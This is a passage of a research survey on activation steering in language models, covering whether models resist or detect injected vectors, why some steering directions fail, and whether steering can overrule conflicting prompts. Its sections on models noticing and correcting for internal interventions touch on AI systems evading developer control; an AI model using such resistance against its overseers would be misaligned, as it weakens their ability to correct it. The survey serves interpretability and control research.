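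Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector. But they didn't try larger multiples of the vector, which they list as a next step, so the multiples they used may just have been too small. How close a behavior already is to its maximum may matter too. Steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it in all three models, and the researchers think this is because safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If larger models start closer to that maximum, the same shift in log-odds would change their probabilities less.

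The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues more broadly that steering works only when it is strong enough to stop the model recovering but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent, and that this range may disappear as models improve. It tested Gemma 3 models of several sizes with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon, and the steering vector, built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk", pushed towards "owl". The post compared how often each model answered "owl" with how much its performance fell on five simple Python problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, whereas larger ones became incoherent first.

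On two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, the window also narrowed as size increased across the three smaller models. This is a small test with crude vectors, and commenters pointed out that better directions or edits at several layers might work. One commenter reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters in Gemma 3 with a method that edits weights instead of activations. The post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, and that making a model state a specific falsehood is especially hard. If so, the result mainly concerns how firmly the answer is stored in the model. The additive view predicts the same result, since a firmly stored fact requires a larger dose and the text may become incoherent before the dose is large enough.

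Other studies have found the opposite trend. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) steered Pythia models, a family of research models without chat training. Steering could shift 5 of 23 concepts in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The average effect grew about 3.4 times, but both measures levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest models may represent too few concepts clearly enough to steer, so this trend might not continue in much larger models.

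*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested refusal-related features in Gemma-2 models by steering at layer 20. Within the available range of strengths, 88 of 100 features worked in the 2-billion-parameter model and 73 of 75 worked in the 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison favours the larger model because layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger one. Steering the smaller model two layers deeper reduced the share of features that worked from 88% to 73%.

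These results don't establish that steering gets harder as models become more capable. Size seems to matter less than the behaviour, the layer and the strength of the model's existing preference. The best evidence of increasing resistance comes from facts that larger models know well and refusals that their training already favours. Under the additive view, steering should also have less visible effect in both cases.

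### Whether models detect the vector

The restart experiments show that off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. A model that could detect the vector itself might resist before the vector affected the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this ability by injecting the activation pattern of a known concept into Claude models and asking them about their internal states. The models sometimes reported an injected concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, but Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

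A model may correctly answer "yes" without having detected anything. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that injected vectors made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes to any question, and that this explained all of its apparent success on yes/no detection questions. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* applied a similar check to other open models by asking unrelated factual questions, and concluded that the models didn't meet its criteria for introspection.

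Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. They think the models respond to anything unusual, whatever its source. This weakens the case for introspection more than the case for resistance, because a model could return to its task without identifying where a disturbance came from, as long as it treated the disturbance as irrelevant.

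In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. A model's answer may reflect what it has learned to say about itself, including denials that it has mental states. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are company models that outside researchers can't examine in this way, so Shiller thinks researchers with access need to show that those models are different.

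Even reliable detection may not help a model resist. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report injected concepts. Before training, the models detected 0% to 8% of injected concepts that weren't in the training data. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5% and correctly named 71.2%, with no false alarms when nothing was injected. One trained model also correctly rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, so the detectors weren't responding to just any disturbance.

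The researchers then used vectors to push five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The trained versions of all five gave more wrong answers than the untrained versions, though they should have given fewer if detection protected a model's task. The smallest increase was from 24% to 29%, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the largest was from 14% to 40%, in Gemma 2 9B.

Some of this increase may come from side effects of the training. At high steering strengths, untrained models often wrote gibberish, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The training also damaged other abilities. Without any steering, one trained model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think the signal a model uses to report an injection doesn't feed back into the computation that produces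 the answer. They suggest that developers would probably have to train a model to answer correctly while the vector is active before it would use that signal to protect its task.

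## The view that the direction itself is the limit

If the direction is the limit, the bridge vector would also fail on "Write anything you like". There may be no single direction that produces the behaviour on every input, or there may be one that the researcher failed to find. Neither problem depends on the prompt's task, but a better vector can help only with the second.

### Disagreement among the training examples

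Braun's 36 datasets all use nearly the same format, a question with two permitted answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Reliability still varies widely between them, with the share of anti-steerable inputs ranging from 3% to 50%. In the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun built the vectors. In the six least steerable, about half the inputs were anti-steerable, and some ways of building the vectors made the behaviour less likely on average.

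On some inputs, steering shifts the model's behavior the wrong way. Weak steering can't easily explain this, because stronger steering should shift the behavior further in that direction. Resistance from the model could cancel the effect of steering, but it's unclear why resistance would reverse it.

Braun looked for the cause in the training examples. The steering vector is the average of 250 activation differences, and cosine similarity measures how closely a single difference aligns with that average. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In datasets with higher average similarity, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant.

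Disagreement among the differences also shortens the steering vector, which is their average. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is one divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets (an angle of about 60 degrees) and below 0.25 for the least steerable (more than 75 degrees). So even for behaviours that steer well, the vector is an average of examples that point in quite different directions.

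Braun mostly added each vector at its own length, so the datasets with the most disagreement, which had the shortest vectors, were also steered the least strongly. Some of the difference in average effect could therefore come from steering strength, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. The inputs that steering moved in the wrong direction are better evidence, since shortening a vector shouldn't change the sign of its effect.

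A related predictor is how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and calculated

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[½(σ₊² + σ₋²)]

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two groups on the line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their spreads. A high d′ means two tight, distant clusters, and it also went with more reliable steering. If the clusters overlap, a shift that takes the average negative example to the average positive one will take some examples too far and leave others short.

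Standard classifiers found directions that separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even in the least steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction was available, because Braun measured the separation on the same examples that the classifiers had learned from. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups.

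It's less clear that disagreement causes unreliable steering. Braun also built vectors from six other kinds of training prompt, adding instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both. When the prompt included an instruction and left the answer open, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. But these vectors were no more reliable. Across the seven kinds of prompt, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. Much of the agreement probably comes from the instruction, which is nearly identical in every pair, so that agreement isn't evidence about the behaviour.

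Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in very different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This fits Braun's view that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour. But results for individual inputs matched much less well, and for some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated, so an input that one vector moves the wrong way may respond correctly to another. The experiments also used only one model and multiple-choice answers, and almost always the same steering strength.

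### Whether the output can use the direction

A direction can represent a concept consistently and still have no effect on the next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests for this with the logit lens, which uses the model's final conversion step to turn the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores. It measures how often the correct answer gets the highest score. Across 24 groups of simple questions, each with two possible classes of answer, the highest rate at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

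Results varied widely between concepts. For continents, the score was about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the score was below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point. Scores measured in a small Gemma model predicted steering effects in the Llama model almost as well (0.88), which suggests that the difficulty comes from the concept rather than from the particular vector.

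If the model's final conversion of activations into token scores is roughly linear, adding a vector changes each token's score by approximately the score that token would get from the vector alone. A vector that gives high scores to unrelated tokens therefore pushes the model towards those tokens instead of the target.

Whether steering works also depends on the layer. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of five groups of questions, while the logit lens recovered none. Steering had no effect at that layer, though it worked at later ones. So a vector that fails at one layer may still represent a concept that researchers could steer at another.

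These correlations come from carefully matched groups of questions. In the five less uniform groups, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The logit-lens score also tends to be low when the model doesn't know the answer, so some concepts that look unsteerable may be ones the model never learned properly.

For SAE latents, geometry mainly predicts how much steering strength is needed. *Look Before You Steer* measured the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose directions had many close neighbours needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. This is probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, some of which also favour refusal. That fits the additive view, because an isolated direction just needs more strength. But at a deep layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46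 of 100 latents did not raise refusal by ten points at any strength tested, up to 20.

### When more strength changes the behaviour

On the additive view, adding more of the same vector should produce more of the same behaviour. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. A single vector, trained by gradient descent, steers a language model for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers for that task and not the other three.

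A straight line can't describe this pattern, because if the log-odds of negative sentiment rose steadily with strength, they wouldn't return to normal at a higher strength. But a neural network can easily produce the pattern. Suppose three units in a later layer switch on when the strength passes 1, 2 and 3, and each then grows in proportion to how far the strength exceeds its threshold. If the output adds the first and third and subtracts twice the second, it is zero up to strength 1, peaks at strength 2, and returns to zero from strength 3 onwards. Several such combinations could make the same direction trigger different behaviours at different strengths.

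Hewitt's other experiment adds two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but the sum steers for a third, unrelated task. If each vector stood for a concept that the model simply adds to the others, the sum should produce both behaviours.

Critics can object that Hewitt designed these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference of means comes from ordinary text. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is also an odd object and that trained vectors usually steer better, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair answer to someone who believes that every direction has a fixed meaning. But reliability depends on how often vectors built in the usual way behave like this, which we can't estimate from two constructed examples. The persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues had steady effects at moderate strengths, and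 Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

The practical risk is that researchers misinterpret a strength sweep. If a behaviour disappears as strength increases, the text may have become incoherent, or the model may have returned to its task. Hewitt's result adds the possibility that the vector now represents something else in the later layers.

### Steering as a large push

A successful vector might work by putting the model into the state it naturally reaches when it does the task. Shih and colleagues tested this idea with their shuffled prompts, whose worked examples pair words with the wrong answers. These prompts still require an answer but don't set a coherent task that could compete with the vector.

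They steered Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish, using 64 new prompts for each. They made every edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt. Their reference edit, which copies in the correct prompt's activations from the chosen layer onwards, made each model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. It raised the log-odds of the right answer against an alternative by an average of 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effect of each edit as a fraction of that gain.

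| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Prompt's own natural change, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
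| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The most surprising result is that the one-layer transplant achieves less than 2% of the reference gain, even though it puts exactly the right activation where the function vector works. One likely reason is that earlier token positions still contain the shuffled examples, which later layers can read again. The function vector must therefore work in some way other than restoring the natural activation at that point.

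The vector has almost no effect at the size of the natural change and works only when it is much larger. The additive view also predicts this. If the effect is proportional to length, a vector that scores 0.544 at full length should score 0.007 when it is 77 times shorter, which is what the researchers measured in Qwen. The same calculation for Llama, with a vector 26 times shorter, gives 0.032, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.017. The natural-size test is therefore evidence against the idea that steering recreates a natural state, but not against the additive view.

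Steering required a particular direction only in Llama. Even the change that the prompt itself produces in the activations, scaled to the function vector's length, moved Llama slightly away from the right answer. In Qwen, other directions worked about as well, so successful steering there is weak evidence that the function vector represents the past tense.

Two further tests, each with several vectors, make it less likely that the vector gives the model a lasting instruction. In the first, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted the vector into a separate internal state, its effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. In the second, the prompt assigned the correct answer to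 one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not switch with it. A vector like this could work on the prompts used to build it and fail when a different prompt gives the same words another role.

In the same paper, Shih and colleagues describe a more meaningful edit. They trained a Qwen model to solve a puzzle by writing down the puzzle's current state after each move, then changed the model's internal value for one part of that state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A function vector built for the first version achieved 64%, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activations that stores the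 state, a difference that can't be seen from the answers alone.

The comparison with natural activations covers only one task and one layer in each model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked there. It is therefore a study of how successful steering works and doesn't measure how often steering fails. Differences in task, layer or strength could also explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama. The transplant replaced only the last token's activation, so a natural task state could still exist at other positions or across several layers.

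### Concepts that a probe can read but a vector can't move

Sometimes a probe can reliably detect a concept in a model's activations, but a vector fails to steer the model. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied this with medical exam questions and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering was meant to prevent an error Liu calls overthinking, where the model gets a question right in at least six of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. The prompt also asks for the correct answer, so there is no competing task.

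Liu tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength, with a full test set of 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors aimed at specific kinds of error changed it by −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers, but it made at least as many right answers wrong as it corrected. A refusal vector worked with the same code, and taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the errors could be corrected.

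The overthinking direction seems to be part of the problem because it isn't specific to overthinking. About 88% of it overlaps with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Adding this general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though it points towards the activations of correct answers. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu thinks the signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer the question, though the direction may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning. A small trained network that adjusted its edit to each activation did better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points, but it still made 104 correct answers wrong while correcting 140.

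The probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% that always guessing "other" would score. It recognised only 34% of the overthinking cases. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering based on that distinction still produced no significant gain.

Correctness is also an unusually hard target for a fixed vector, because the correct answer changes with each medical question and the vector doesn't contain it. A bridge vector only has to make certain words more likely, whatever the question. Liu's result is therefore strong evidence that steering can fail without a competing task, but it may not apply to steering toward topics or styles.

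Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap at different stages of training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, and four families of short-answer tasks. After only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes could already read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. Xun then steered along each probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effects did not clearly differ. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way.

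The effect stayed flat at every steering strength tested. At a strength of 1, steering changed the score of the right answer relative to its closest rival by at most 0.016, which changes the odds by less than 2%. The models did represent the variable more strongly as training went on. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the natural activity along the probe's direction grew 57-fold, but steering along it still hardly affected the answer.

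This evidence is limited. A model that has completed 1,000 training steps has learned very little, so the early probes may be detecting differences in the wording of the prompts. With 48 comparisons, about two should look significant by chance. A repeat with two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but it was weaker.

More importantly, Xun tested only the direction that was best for reading information from the activations, and several directions can be equally good for that. In Liu's experiments, probes and differences of means classified three kinds of error almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, although their directions had similarities of only 0.23 to 0.54. The Pythia results are a good reason not to choose a steering vector by its probe's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that no direction would have worked.

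### Whether a failed vector was badly estimated

For most of these failures, a good direction may exist and the researcher may have collected the wrong activations, which would be less discouraging for steering. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their least steerable datasets.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models towards refusal, readable nonsense, concepts such as dogs or coffee, and styles such as heavy emoji use. They added the vector in the same way each time, searched over the same layers and strengths, and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. A judge model counted a response as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

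Steering succeeded in 19.8% of cases with vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour, and in 47.6% with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer. The researchers think this is because a good vector comes from a point where the model is about to do something. An activation recorded after the word "dog" encodes that a dog has come up, which isn't the same as a tendency to mention one.

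Activations from before the answer also steered much better on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Some vectors built from finished answers do work, perhaps because a model that has started writing in a style is also preparing to continue in it. When the researchers removed the part of these vectors that pointed in the same direction as the pre-answer activations, the success rate fell, from 52% to 31% in Gemma.

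Activations from before the answer also contain a lot that has nothing to do with the behaviour, such as the chat format and the current question. The researchers therefore ran the end of each prompt by itself, without the part that asked for the behaviour, and subtracted the result. Success rates for vectors made by averaging were:

| Model | Examples of the behaviour only | Minus contrasting examples | Minus the end of the same prompt |
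|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. But the search was the same for every source, and the gaps between sources are large. Someone who tried only the first method on Gemma might have concluded that most of these behaviours had no usable direction.

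This could explain some of Braun's failures, because the standard vectors there use activations recorded at an answer already filled in. But Braun also built vectors from the last token of prompts with instructions, before any answer, and those were no more reliable. This might be because Braun steered dispositions and opinions in one older model, with a fixed layer and mostly a fixed strength, while the other study steered more concrete behaviours in free text and tuned the layer and strength for each source. Nobody has yet shown that a better source would make steering reliable on the datasets where half of the inputs move the wrong way.

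In at least one case, the problem was clearly how the direction was estimated. Xu and colleagues trained vectors that worked on the psychopathy questions where differences of means had barely any effect, so there was a suitable fixed direction that averaging had missed.

Better estimates of the direction don't remove every failure. Even with the best source and method in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, about 14% of responses failed in Gemma, 23% in Qwen and 41% in Llama. The test questions were everyday ones unrelated to the steered behaviour, so they competed with it only a little. But the model still had to answer them, and some of these failures may come from that competing task rather than from the direction.

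## Whether steering can overrule a prompt that asks for something else

An opposing prompt is the hardest case for a steering vector. Suppose a user asks for a sponge cake recipe and adds "Do not mention bridges", while a researcher steers the model towards talking about a bridge. If the vector works on neutral prompts but fails on this one, its direction can't be the only problem. Either the steering was too weak to outweigh the request, or the request made the vector less effective. Most researchers who have tested vectors against opposing instructions only looked at which one wins, so their results are less useful for explaining why.

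### Programming languages and libraries

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) comes closest to testing interference directly. The paper tested whether steering could move a model toward one of two programming languages or libraries, first with neutral prompts and then with prompts that requested the other option. The five pairs were Python and C++; PyTorch and TensorFlow (machine learning); C++'s standard library (STL) and the Boost libraries that extend it; Matplotlib and Seaborn (plotting); and NumPy and CuPy, which do the same array calculations on an ordinary processor and a graphics card, respectively.

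Each vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts for one option and on prompts for the other, and the researchers added it at every token position of one layer. For four of the pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts for each option and 100 neutral prompts that mentioned neither. For Python and C++, the researchers took 162 problems from an existing benchmark and removed the lines that gave away the language to make them neutral. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to test the steering. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer used the target.

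Neutral prompts still set a task, but either option would serve it. Without steering, the three models nearly always fell back on common tools such as Python and NumPy, and they rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. With steering, CodeGemma-7B often switched almost completely to the target. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was similarly steerable overall, though more easily towards common targets, and Llama-3.1-8B responded more weakly and less evenly. Many of the vectors still worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option:

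| Pair | Usual choice without steering | Steering against an opposing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Python / C++ | Python | Strong towards Python |
| PyTorch / TensorFlow | PyTorch | Strong in both directions |
| STL / Boost | STL | Strong towards STL, weaker towards Boost |
| Matplotlib / Seaborn | Matplotlib | Weaker towards Seaborn |
| NumPy / CuPy | NumPy | Strong towards NumPy, weaker towards CuPy |

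Rare libraries were already harder to steer toward with neutral prompts. If the effects of steering and prompting add in log-odds, an opposing request will make the gap between common and rare libraries more visible. Suppose that with a neutral prompt a model picks NumPy 88% of the time and CuPy 12%, which are log-odds of about 2 and −2. Suppose also that a vector adds 5 to its target's log-odds and that a request for the other library subtracts 4. With a neutral prompt, steering raises NumPy to 99.9% and CuPy to 95%, so control looks nearly complete for both. With an opposing request, steering gets NumPy to 95% but CuPy to only 27%.

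The vector has the same effect in all four cases, so a drop under opposing prompts isn't enough to show interference. Rahman and colleagues measured the share of answers that used the target, but they would have needed the log-odds with and without the vector under both kinds of prompt to detect interference.

The relationship between the libraries may also affect how well steering works. Seaborn draws its plots with Matplotlib, Boost code usually also uses the standard library, and CuPy's functions are modeled on NumPy's. In these pairs, the rare option is close to being the common one plus something extra, so a model that only partly responds to the vector will probably write the common one. Steering worked in both directions between PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are complete alternatives to each other.

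The vector might also just disrupt the model's use of the request, so that the model returns to its default library. Common libraries would then look easy to steer towards even if the vector's direction had nothing to do with them. The researchers didn't report a norm-matched control, which would have shown how often this happens. Disruption is unlikely to explain the TensorFlow result, though, because a model that ignored a request for PyTorch would probably still write PyTorch.

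### Prompts that contain both instructions

In the code study, the vector pushed the model against the only request in the prompt. When a prompt contains two conflicting instructions, the vector pushes the model toward one and away from the other.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the user's message. For example, one might ask for JSON, a structured data format, and the other for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed more than 94% of such instructions when there was no conflict, but followed the system message only 10% of the time when the two messages disagreed.

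The researchers trained a probe for each of four conflicts between the system message and the user's message. Each probe predicted, from the activation just before the answer, which message the model would follow. They averaged the four probe directions to get a vector for steering the model towards the system message. They generated 768 answers at each setting, using every instruction in both the system and user roles, and excluded broken text. The model followed the system message in 13% of answers without steering and in 53% at the best steering strength.

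Steering strength doesn't explain this gain, because at the same strength the averaged direction reached 40% and the four individual directions reached only 11% to 26%. A different direction best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts, but steering with it reached only 16% and caused refusals and repetition.

It's less clear that the vector gave the system message more authority. In the tense conflict, one message asks for the past tense and the other for the present. The steered model followed the system message 95% of the time in one arrangement, but compliance stayed close to zero when the researchers swapped the two instructions. In the JSON conflict, compliance was 85% in one arrangement and almost zero in the other. A vector that gave the system message more authority should work in both arrangements. This one seems to push the model toward one tense and one format, partly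 regardless of which message asks for them.

Zeng (2025) had a similar problem with the same model in *Who is In Charge?*. Zeng found that Llama-3.1-8B gives much more weight to an instruction if the prompt says that most professionals follow it. In 71% of those prompts, the majority's instruction contributed at least as much to the first predicted token as the minority's did. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the system message contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. Zeng therefore took the difference between the average activations in the two kinds of conflict, to see whether adding it would make the model treat the system message more like a majority opinion.

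In one test, the user asked about the capital of China and wanted at least 30 words, while the system message asked for fewer than five. At low steering strengths, the model wrote a long sentence about Beijing, as the user wanted. The answers became shorter at higher strengths, but by strength 10 the model was writing "I is a fascinating city known at the West." When Zeng swapped the two length instructions, steering again shortened the answer, which now went against the system message.

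In another pair of conflicting instructions, the system message asked for at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. At steering strength 8, the model used it 20 times. With the instructions swapped, it used the word 339 times, mostly by repeating one meaningless phrase.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following in general, whichever role gave the instruction. But the vector might just make text shorter or more repetitive, which happens to satisfy one of the two instructions. A random vector of the same magnitude also shortened the answer when the system message asked for brevity. Zeng's explanation better fits a test in which the system message demanded French and the user English. The unsteered model wrote a blog post in French. With weak steering, it replied in English that it could only respond in French, which partly respects both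 instructions. These are single examples, so they can't settle the question.

Steering probably failed to help the system message because of the direction used. Zeng's probes for system-user conflicts pointed in very different directions from those for social conflicts, so a vector that contrasts the two kinds of conflict may carry little information about which side wins within either kind. Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their vector from the outcomes of system-user conflicts, and it worked much better in the same model.

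### Choosing one skill or following both

Many competing requests are compatible, so satisfying both would be better than changing which one the model follows. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, tested this with agent skills, which are instruction files that tell a coding agent how to do a particular job. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, with both skills in a pair covering the same job. For example, two skills for commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to code, might ask for different extra lines. Each skill has six rules and a worked example. Only one of the six rules contradicts the other skill, and three are exclusive, meaning that nothing in the other skill affects them.

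Models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was the only skill in the prompt, but only 61% to 62% when the prompt also contained the competing skill. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed all of one skill's exclusive rules and none of the other's, which the researchers call a takeover.

They then steered three small models towards the skill that had lost. The steering vector was the average activation at the prompt's last token when the first-listed skill won, minus the average when the second-listed skill won. Both averages excluded the job being tested. The table shows what happened to outputs that were takeovers without steering, at the setting that switched the winner most often.

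| Model | Other skill takes over | Same skill still takes over | Follows both skills | Random vector: other skill takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 26% | 8% | 0% |

The random vectors had the same length and went into the same layer, so the direction matters. The estimates are rough because there were only 16 jobs. For Qwen3-4B, the interval around 49% runs from 30% to 68%.

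Most of the remaining outputs followed a mix of rules but fully satisfied neither skill. No setting made a model follow both skills in more than 13% of outputs, and in Llama-3.1-8B a random vector did just as well. Steering barely changed the total share of achievable rules that the models followed, which in Qwen2.5-7B was 56% both before and after steering.

Stronger steering is unlikely to help. When the strength was doubled in Qwen3-4B, up to 44% of outputs followed none of the exclusive rules from either skill. The models can combine the skills, however. They followed 90% to 96% of the achievable rules when both files ended with a worked example that followed both skills. The limit is therefore in the vector, which represents the difference between one skill winning and the other winning and doesn't represent an answer that satisfies both.

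Razmara and colleagues also built vectors for each job from activations recorded while the model was writing with one skill or the other. These changed which skill won about as often as random vectors did. This fits the earlier finding that activations from before the answer make better steering vectors, although the more successful vector was also averaged over 15 jobs instead of one.

### Steering with and without the matching instruction

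None of these studies compares the strength of a vector with the strength of the instruction it opposes. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, provide a rough comparison, although their vectors and instructions always pushed in the same direction. They built a vector for each instruction, such as "answer in lowercase", from the difference in activations between prompts with and without it. For these format instructions, they added just enough of the vector at each token to bring the activation along that direction to its average level on prompts that contained the instruction.

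One experiment used four models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2) and 163 prompts about format and language. When the prompt left out the format or language instruction, the models satisfied it by chance about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction but no steering, they satisfied it 60% to 90% of the time. Adding steering to the instruction noticeably improved results in two of the four models, but only the improvement in Phi-3 was statistically significant.

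The vector raised the log-odds by about 1.4 (from 10% to 30%), while the instruction raised them by 2.6 to 4.4 (from 10% to between 60% and 90%), roughly two to three times as much. If the two had opposed each other and their effects had simply added up, the instruction would usually have outweighed the vector. This estimate is rough because the averages combine very different instructions. For some of them, no layer improved the results, so the researchers didn't steer at all.

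The study also shows that steering can help a model follow the weaker of two conflicting parts of a prompt. One prompt asked what steps to follow in documenting something, then told the model not to use the word "step". The model used the word anyway until it was steered. A vector built from instructions to avoid a word made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues built one from instructions to include the word and subtracted it. Someone who had tried only the first vector might have concluded that the prompt had overruled the steering.

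### Multiple choice and open text

Earlier work on opposing prompts mostly used multiple-choice questions, which let researchers measure small changes precisely. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the system or user message to encourage or discourage the target behaviour. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the average logit difference.

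The slope of that line is the vector's effect per unit of strength, which under the additive view shouldn't depend on the prompt. On average, steering became less effective under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Datasets with steep slopes under the original prompt usually had steep slopes under the changed ones too, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be perfect even if the new prompts had halved every slope.

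This is some evidence against strict addition, but it isn't clear that the prompt's request was the cause, because the average includes prompts that encouraged the behaviour as well as ones that discouraged it. Tan and colleagues also compared each transferred vector with one built under the new prompt. The transferred vector tended to do relatively worse when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). The old direction may not suit the new prompt, in which case a rebuilt vector would recover some of the effect.

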